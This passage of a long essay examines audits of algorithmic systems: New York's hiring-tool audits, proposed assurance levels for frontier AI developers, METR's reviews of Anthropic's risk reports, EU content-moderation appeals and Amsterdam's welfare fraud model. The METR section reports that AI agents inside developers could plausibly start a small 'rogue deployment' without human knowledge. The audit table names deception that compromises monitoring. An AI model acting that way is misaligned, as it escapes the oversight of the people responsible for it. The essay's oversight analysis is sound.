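The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by failing to post an audit. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their software fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing is exempt or breaking the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, or employers with worse results may have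 chosen not to publish them. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right, because the people who knew the results could also decide whether the law applied.

The city did little to find out. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), gives some of the figures. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17. The city received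 only two complaints. When the auditors made 12 test calls to its telephone line, staff routed three correctly.

Even if the telephone line had worked perfectly, it would have brought in few complaints. Applicants often don't know that software is screening them, according to the Comptroller's statement (reprinted in 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). They rely on the employer to notify them, and the employer may believe the law doesn't apply.

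The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still presented the Comptroller's findings as the main development under the law. They also describe a different approach in Illinois, where amendments in force since January 2026 forbid discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice. A ban on discrimination doesn't depend on an audit, though someone still has to detect the discrimination. Better inspections in New York would catch employers who ignore the law, but not those who have written their hiring policy to stay outside it. To reach those employers, the city would have to require every employer that uses screening software to disclose it, whatever weight the employer gives the score.

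### What an audit of an AI developer would verify

Developers of the most capable AI models have more to keep secret than employers do, and no single number like the impact ratio describes the risks from their systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes that outside auditors check what a developer says about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and good industry practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by an AI system, theft or tampering, and harms from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence.

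The proposal calls for auditing the whole company because an accurate audit of one part can still mislead people about the rest. A developer's public chatbot may be safe while an internal version has fewer restrictions and wider permissions. Someone may loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. Even if the public service is well protected, a thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and run it without any safeguards. Auditors would therefore examine the models, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and who makes decisions about safety.

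Audits would come in four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs:

| Level | Duration | Main access | What could escape the auditors | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, including the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of logs; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
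| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything about the models, the training data and safety decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all infrastructure; unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly rely on the company's statements about things they can't test. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff about how decisions are really made, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 as infeasible. At any level, an audit's verdict should expire when something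 it depends on changes, such as the model version or the safety filters.

To protect confidential material, the proposal borrows methods from company takeovers and other fields. Auditors could work at the company's offices or on devices it monitors, and different auditors could see different parts of the material. They could run their tests in a sealed environment where they can't copy the model and the company can't watch. The company would have to promise not to train on the test questions. Its board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full audit report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

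This means the public could not repeat the audit. The proposal instead asks auditors to record their methods and reasoning well enough for another auditor or an oversight body to repeat it. That is a reasonable compromise if an oversight body exists and inspects some audits. Otherwise, people outside the company have to trust the auditor much as they previously had to trust the developer.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

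The best-documented outside reviews so far come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In October 2025 it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic had shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the report with METR. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts this review among the first audits at AAL-1. That assessment isn't independent, because several people who worked on the proposal are METR employees. However, METR's later reviews give enough detail for readers to judge for themselves.

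METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic argued that the model could not yet replace even the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model to settle the question, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR saw the survey questions, summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of research. It also drew on unpublished material from an earlier review.

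The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. A 40% chance would hardly support the conclusion that the risk was very low.

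Five employees first gave a higher answer, but after Anthropic contacted them, four said the chance was below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this as a no in its report. Anthropic followed up with the employees whose answers implied more risk, so any corrections were likely to lower the estimate. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

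METR also disputed the reasoning, because AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example if people still chose the research directions but AI ran every experiment. Anthropic had also assumed that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in other fields. METR thought this was probably true but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

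Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had run its own tests of the model, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a risky field of science. With Anthropic's published evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Explaining this made the audit more useful, because a reader who learned only that METR agreed would not know how weak the survey was. The review also seems to have led to a correction. In a second version, METR assumes that Anthropic will revise its report to mention the missing answer.

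Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it was never published. METR still wants to limit such rights to removing sensitive information.

METR got closer to this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop.

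None of the four companies could veto this report. However, until it approved the use of its unpublished information, any of them could have withdrawn without readers knowing. The companies could also remove such information, and METR disclosed a removal only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these terms makes them easier to assess, but a good deal could stay hidden under the same terms if an auditor were less candid.

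Outside review also remains partly optional. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to look after the company's public mission, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The blogger Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

### What the law requires of developers

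California's law on leading AI developers took effect in January 2026. According to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any evaluations by third parties. A developer that has had none can simply say so. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that in September the governor signed two more bills that set standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems.

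New York's RAISE Act also relies on transparency, though the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the state initially passed something similar to an audit requirement. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes Illinois, which passed its law in July 2026, as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models.

Illinois law requires developers of leading AI models to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Reviews in the United States will therefore no longer all be voluntary.

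In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets developers do this themselves. A voluntary code of practice asks companies that sign it to bring in independent evaluators. There are exceptions, for example if a company can show that its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or can't find a qualified evaluator.

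Article 43 of the Act provides for two kinds of assessment for high-risk systems, one by the provider and one by an approved outside body. Hiring software falls under the first, so its provider will not need an outside auditor. The EU adopted the postponement of its high-risk rules in June 2026, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, and the rules for hiring software, including the duty to self-assess, will now apply from December 2027.

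### Who pays, which model and whose records

Laws and professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this is too crude for audits of AI agents, particularly when the auditor also uses AI. They grade independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor (P) | What the two AI systems share (S) | Who could have altered the evidence (E) |
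|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, tools and safeguards | The agent, which wrote its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools or safeguards, with a different model version | The AI provider, which keeps the logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service, with models from different vendors | The provider, but only before it commits the records to an outside log |
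| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with a right to access | No trained component, with fixed programs for the most important checks | Only someone who can break into the protected hardware that produced the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

g = min(P, S, E)

Suppose a regulator appoints and pays an auditor, who then uses the audited company's own AI model and relies on that model's account of what it did. The grades are P = 3, S = 0 and E = 0. The audit as a whole gets 0, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. A shared model may miss the same faults, and a false record can mislead even an honest auditor. If the company won't disclose which models and tools it uses, S can't be higher than 1.

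Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what their model of correlated errors implies. They assume that an AI agent misses 10% of faults. A second agent from the same model family shares most of its blind spots, so it catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. If an internal audit team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, then even for faults that leave a record it reports

0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9%

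of those the first agent missed. An outside firm that uses the same model family does little better. Assuming it reports 90% of what it catches, it gets to 8.9%. An internal team with models from other vendors and a fixed program for some checks could reach 51.6% for the faults that are hardest to catch. In this model, changing the auditor's technology does far more than hiring an outsider.

None of these figures comes from real audits. With other plausible assumptions, the 5.9% could be from 2.0% to 15.7%, and the 51.6% falls to 30.6% if mixing vendors adds less independence than assumed. The general point about shared blind spots has better support, since it draws on Kohli's measurement of nine AI judges. The calculation leaves out faults that a human auditor might find without AI. It has little bearing on METR, whose staff tested models and read documents themselves.

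The three questions are still useful for the audits described above. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that Local Law 144's definition of an independent auditor covers only the first. An outside auditor paid by an employer would get P = 2, but could still be working from figures the employer or vendor selected. METR was also an outside organisation, but it had no independent record of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with employees, so it would have had little chance of noticing any errors in Anthropic's summaries.

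The overall grade should appear with its three parts because audits with the same overall grade can perform very differently. For example, an audit with grades of 3, 3 and 1 would detect no altered logs in this model, while one with grades of 1, 3 and 3 would detect 60% of them, although both have an overall grade of 1.

Even highly graded evidence can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring system that stopped reading web pages after 8,388,608 bytes, so its record of a longer page covered only the first part. They want each important record to show whether the observation finished and what it left out.

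### Capture, narrow scope, cost and secrecy

Auditors who depend on the companies they examine may become too lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors getting most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. There are so few leading AI developers that one of them could easily provide more than that share of a specialised auditor's fees.

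The proposal calls for public registers of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for lenient terms. It also calls for a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States created for auditors of listed companies after Enron. These measures would help, but METR's experience suggests that money is only part of the problem. An auditor who relies on a company's goodwill for access also has a reason to soften criticism. A legal right to access, with auditors appointed by someone other than the company, would be a more complete solution. Illinois has made the audit compulsory, but the developer still hires the auditor.

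Scope is a problem even for a fully independent auditor. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the audits in Illinois will test whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, so a company with a vague framework might pass more easily than one with a demanding framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let auditors choose their own methods and also apply outside standards, but it acknowledges that there are no agreed detailed criteria yet. Until there are, a broad audit will depend heavily on the auditor's judgment, and two competent auditors may well disagree. A narrow audit, such as one based on the impact ratio, is easier to repeat but can leave out a lot.

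Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of the revenue of a company that just met the Illinois threshold. It would be a much heavier burden for a small developer, which is a good reason to have a threshold. The shortage of qualified people may be harder to solve, especially since many experts own shares in the companies they would audit. The proposal would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly but let other team members do so if they disclose it.

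Sharing access creates risks because someone could steal an auditor's copy of a model or a security document. Secure offices and monitored devices, which other industries have long used, work well for protecting documents. How to protect the models is less certain. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a protected environment in which neither side has to reveal its secrets, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. This uncertainty matters less at AAL-1, where auditors can do most of their testing without a copy of the weights, but it is a serious obstacle at AAL-3, where they would need full access to every model.

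## Appeals against automated content moderation in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires large social media companies in the European Union to pay for a yearly independent audit of how their systems work as a whole. It also lets users appeal individual decisions about a post or an account, both within the company and before an outside body. Companies must publish a record of their decisions. Software makes or prepares a large share of these decisions, and there are far too many for people to review them all.

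### One photograph on Facebook

In December 2025, a Czech photographer of artistic nudes asked for an outside review after Facebook removed one of the pictures. It showed a nude person with both nipples blurred, as Meta, Facebook's owner, requires. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the case but doesn't say how Meta found the photo. Usually a program flags an upload or another user reports it, and then a program or a person decides whether to remove it. Removal goes further than the notes that volunteers add to posts on X, because other users can no longer see the post and judge it.

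Article 17 of the DSA requires the company to send the user a statement of reasons. It must give the facts, the law or company rule that the post broke, any use of automation, and the ways to appeal.

The user can then complain to the company free of charge under Article 20, which is reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. If the complaint shows that the post broke neither the law nor the company's rules, the company must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the company may not take them "solely on the basis of automated means". The rule still allows a model to recommend a result and a person to approve it. The experiments with radiologists and paid raters suggest that such a person would miss many of the model's mistakes.

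In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that appeals on Facebook and Instagram had a more basic defect, in that users could not explain themselves or submit evidence (European Interest, *Commission: Meta and TikTok had violated EU Digital Services Act*). The photographer therefore probably could not have pointed out the blurring. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026).

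Under Article 21, users can also turn to a certified out-of-court dispute body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. It asks the platform for the post and checks whether the decision followed the platform's own rules, with reference to human rights. Submitting a dispute there is free for the user. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees, as KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) explains. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the body's decision. The photographer won, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026.

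### 630 million statements of reasons

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the Commission, without the post itself or any personal data. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day.

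The platforms' entries in the database are too inconsistent to give a reliable total of how many of these decisions software made alone. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, which is about 154 million, or a quarter of all the statements from the eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although Meta describes extensive automated moderation in its own periodic reports. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already pointed out this contradiction. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partly automated but elsewhere reported very high levels of full automation. The true share of fully automated decisions is therefore probably well above a quarter.

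Even the number of decisions is uncertain. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own reports for the same six months. They counted only actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
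| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Platforms may count differently in the two places, so a gap doesn't prove that either figure is false. X's entries are harder to explain. It submitted about 220,000 statements, nearly all about "synthetic media", and reported handling practically all the cases without automation on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. X's statements also reached the database a median of 31 days after the decision, although the law requires submission "without undue delay".

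Many entries are also vague. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that more than 99.8% of entries refer to the platform's own terms rather than a law. Platforms must put each decision into one of 17 categories, including "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The subcategories of that category include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories such as the protection of minors. A platform that removes a nude photo can therefore often choose between two accurate labels, and no rule specifies which to use. Ranucci and colleagues want separate categories for different types of service and more mandatory fields.

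More precise labels would still not be enough to re-audit the decisions. A researcher can count removals for nudity but can't see whether the nipples in a removed post were blurred. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) defends the database on this point because the database exists to provide transparency at scale and has to exclude personal data. That is fair, but somebody else must then keep the posts and show them to a reviewer.

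### Default decisions and missing posts

Appeals Centre Europe covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. The others fell outside its scope or lacked necessary information. It decided 10,285 disputes, taking 65 days on average:

- in 1,714 (17%), it reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision;
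- in 1,193 (12%), it reviewed the content and upheld the decision;
- in 7,378 (72%), the platform did not supply the content, so it decided for the user by default.

The Appeals Centre therefore overturned 59% of the decisions it could actually review. Counting the default decisions as well would raise the figure to 88%, but these say nothing about whether the platform had been right. The results also differ by type of dispute:

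| Dispute about | Eligible disputes | Reviewed with the content | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post the platform removed | About 2,000 | About 590 | 52% |
| A post the platform left up | Nearly 5,000 | About 2,160 | 63% |
| A suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

For suspended accounts, the Appeals Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. According to the Appeals Centre, platforms sometimes say they can't find the post, or send only the text of the user's profile. A default decision formally favours the user, but it contains no finding about the post and the platform can ignore it, so platforms risk little by refusing to supply evidence. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) counts wrongful account suspensions among the problems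 that Meta's new commitments don't solve.

Nobody knows how often platforms comply with the Appeals Centre's decisions, because they don't consistently tell it what they did. The Appeals Centre reviewed the posts in more than 1,000 hate speech disputes submitted by three civil society organisations. It overturned the platforms' decisions 68% of the time, but knew of only a handful of cases in which they had acted on its ruling. In the others, they had rejected the ruling or not replied.

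Users choose the dispute body, and the platform pays the fee when they win, so a body might attract more business by siding with users. The Appeals Centre still rules against users fairly often. For example, it agreed with the platform in 69% of reviewed disputes about misinformation left online. This makes a strong bias unlikely, but only a second reviewer looking at the same posts could rule out a mild one.

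### What an overturn rate leaves out

The Appeals Centre overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed. It would be a mistake to conclude that platforms are wrong about half the time when they remove a post, because people don't appeal at random. Let e be the share of all removals that are wrong, a the chance that someone appeals a wrong removal, and b the chance that someone appeals a correct one. If reviewers make no mistakes, then

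overturn rate = e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

Very different platforms can produce the same result:

| | Platform with few errors | Platform with many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong removals | 4,000 | 52,000 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 104 (2.6%) | 104 (0.2%) |
| Appeals against correct removals | 96 (0.1%) | 96 (0.2%) |
| Overturn rate | 52% | 52% |

On the first platform, users with a good case are 26 times as likely to appeal as users without one. On the second, both groups are equally likely to appeal. The Appeals Centre would see 200 appeals from each platform, 104 of them successful.

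Meta's own figures for Facebook resemble the first column. It reports a precision of 96% for its automated moderation, which means that 4% of the posts its systems acted on had not broken the rules. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this figure, but it is compatible with the Appeals Centre's overturn rate of 55% for Facebook removals. An error rate of 4% across all 184 million statements from Facebook would still mean over 7 million mistakes in six months.

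Platforms supplied the content in only about a third of the nearly 1,800 removal disputes that the Appeals Centre decided, which adds a second kind of selection. The true error rate among these disputes could be anywhere from about 17%, if platforms were right in all the other cases, to about 84%, if they were wrong in all of them. Platforms might have withheld the posts that were hardest to defend, or they might have lost track of some.

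For posts left online, the overturn rate also depends on which posts campaigners look for. The Appeals Centre reviewed 20 racist comments that a non-profit had reported after a Champions League football match, and overturned Meta's decision on every one. The non-profit had presumably chosen clear cases. The result shows that Instagram left up comments that broke its rules, but not how many such comments it caught.

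A random spot check of 400 removals would settle the question, because reviewers would find about 16 mistakes on the first platform in the table and about 208 on the second. Auditors who carry out yearly audits are well placed to run this check. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) examines the role of sampling in such audits.

### The yearly audits

Article 37 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the DSA, including its rules on complaints. Because the company chooses and pays the auditor, this arrangement would score at most 2 out of 3 for control of the auditor on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

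KPMG, an accounting firm, compared the 23 audit reports that appeared in late 2025. The share of negative opinions on statements of reasons had fallen from 26% to 5% in a year. Negative opinions on complaint systems had become more common, rising from 15% to 24% for the duty to inform users of the result of their complaint. Most of the criticism concerned delay, but auditors also found that some companies had restricted the underlying content or account data too early. KPMG doesn't connect this finding with the dispute bodies, but early restriction might explain why platforms said they couldn't find some posts.

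Auditors' negative opinions on out-of-court disputes rose from none to between 5% and 10%. Auditors found that procedures were missing and that decision notices didn't mention the dispute bodies. The Appeals Centre makes the same complaint about the notices, so two separate sources suggest that many users never learn of their right to take a dispute to these bodies.

These findings mostly concern whether a process exists and runs on time. A company could answer every complaint within a day, mention every dispute body and still reject most justified complaints. KPMG also found that audit reports did not consistently explain how the auditor tested each duty, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone reread a sample of complaints.

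An audit can leave much unresolved, as X's did. The auditor gave no negative opinion on any single duty, but gave a negative opinion overall because of the Commission's many ongoing investigations. X's report (2025) covers the period up to 30 June 2025, the day before Trujillo and colleagues' data begin, so X's database entries could in theory have got worse afterwards. However, Trujillo and colleagues say that X had submitted statements only about illegal content, with serious inconsistencies, ever since the database opened.

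Auditors also tend to avoid reaching conclusions on matters the Commission is investigating. Meta (2024) said in *Meta’s Progress Implementing the Digital Services Act* that its first auditor had reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for this reason. In 2025, Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Avoiding a clash with the regulator is understandable, but it leaves the public without an audit result on some of the most disputed questions. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the third round of reports was still incomplete on 1 December 2026.

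### Are individual appeals worth the effort?

An appeal can correct a mistake for the person affected that no audit would address. In 2025, TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech. The Appeals Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok told the Centre that it had carried out the decision. A lawsuit would hardly have been worthwhile. Appeals also let someone outside the company read the post itself, which the public database does not allow.

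Appeals can also uncover systematic errors. The Slovak association digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups, most of them in Slovak. The Appeals Centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 84% of the cases it reviewed. Most of the posts had either escaped automated filters or never been assessed by the platforms. Facebook's reported overall accuracy, which rounds to 100%, would not reveal such a gap, because the great majority of posts break no rule and a system is right when it leaves them alone.

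The main objection is that very few people appeal. The Appeals Centre received fewer than one eligible dispute for every 50,000 statements of reasons, even comparing a full year of disputes with half a year of statements. digiQ's work shows that a small number of cases can reveal a pattern if someone looks for it. Speakers of a language without such an organisation may be affected by the same faulty filter without anyone noticing.

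People harmed by a post that stays online are in a weaker position than people whose posts are removed. A platform that removes a photo has to notify the photographer, but it has nobody to notify when it overlooks a post that defames a stranger. Victims who find the post may struggle to report it. Reporting a post on Facebook and Instagram took 11 to 20 clicks before Meta promised to reduce it to two, and HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) found obstacles to reporting on every platform it tested. Organisations can search on behalf of victims, but they are less likely to find posts in closed groups. The three organisations that reported hate speech account for nearly half of the posts left online that the Appeals Centre reviewed.

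Volume is a more serious problem for the outside bodies than for the companies. Suppose users complained about 1% of the 237 million decisions that Facebook and Instagram recorded in six months, and each complaint took five minutes to review. About 230 full-time staff could handle them, which a company of Meta's size can afford. The Appeals Centre reviewed the content in about 2,900 disputes in a year, and eligible disputes per month grew ninefold over that year. It also takes 65 days on average, which is far too slow for a post that most people see within hours.

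An outside body can have a larger effect if the company corrects the cause of an error and rechecks similar posts. The Appeals Centre overturned 65 of the 100 removals it reviewed under the rules on restricted goods, enough to justify examining how platforms apply those rules. But it decides each dispute separately and makes no general observations on policy in its decisions. It has given examples to the Commission and national regulators for their report on systemic risks. The DSA lists carrying out dispute bodies' decisions among the ways a platform can reduce such risks. Unless the Commission intervenes, it is largely up to each platform whether to review the thousands of similar posts that nobody appealed.

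## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and the people it would have judged

From 2019 Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and tried to find its mistakes before putting it into regular use. City staff tested it for bias, outside reviewers examined it, and people who live on benefits gave their opinions. In 2023 the city tried it on real applications, could not rule out that it was discriminating, and abandoned it.

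The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, mostly migrants or migrants' children, after using an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021. A year earlier, a court in The Hague had stopped SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it did not balance fraud detection fairly against privacy (*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, 2025).

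### A score for every application

When someone in Amsterdam applies for benefits, a caseworker reads the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced, and payment may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures cited in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It republishes the main article of a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

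Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworkers' first selection, flagging fewer people but finding more of the applications with serious errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

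Smart Check predicted an application's "investigation worthiness", which could reflect an honest mistake on a form as well as fraud. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

For the calculation the city chose an explainable boosting machine. In its simplest form, this method learns a separate curve for each characteristic of an applicant and adds up the results:

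total = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

The program then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. An official can see how many points an applicant got for, say, having several registered addresses, which is impossible with many models that are more complicated. The points don't show whether having several addresses is a good reason for the score.

The 15 characteristics included earlier benefits, assets, income, housing and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model could still be biased, because the remaining characteristics may also differ between groups.

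### Four ways to measure the same bias

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-investigated those it had flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares how the first version treated Dutch citizens and others, using four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
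|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The first measure, like the impact ratio in New York's hiring audits, compares selection rates. Amsterdam chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. By that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

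Choosing one measure had a cost. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others needed no investigation. If the city had evened out the share of wrongly flagged applicants at 15% in both groups, the third measure would have been

Dutch: 15 / 53 = 28%

non-Dutch: 15 / 40 = 37%

So among people whose applications were in order, non-Dutch applicants would still have been more likely to be flagged. As long as the share of applications that need investigating differs between the two groups, no correction can make both measures equal unless the model wrongly flags no one.

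The city also tested the existing process for bias, which developers of such systems rarely do. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the model's bias.

### Reweighting the past

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. A common version of this technique weights cases so that nationality no longer predicts the outcome. Suppose past investigations covered 500 people with a Western nationality and 500 with a non-Western one, and 200 of the first group and 300 of the second turned out to need investigating. If nationality and outcome were unrelated, there would have been 250 in each group. So each of the 200 counts as 250/200 = 1.25 cases, and each of the 300 as 250/300 = 0.83. For people who did not need investigating, the weights are reversed, with each Western case counting as 0.83 and each non-Western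 case as 1.25. This makes the model less likely to rely on characteristics that stand in for nationality.

This worked on the city's older data. The model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, took these results as permission to continue "because it was fair".

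However, the correction made the fourth measure in the table more unequal. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened that gap too. The city didn't notice the wider gap for parents because it had not looked at whether applicants had children. The journalists found it later.

### Approval from the experts, with one exception

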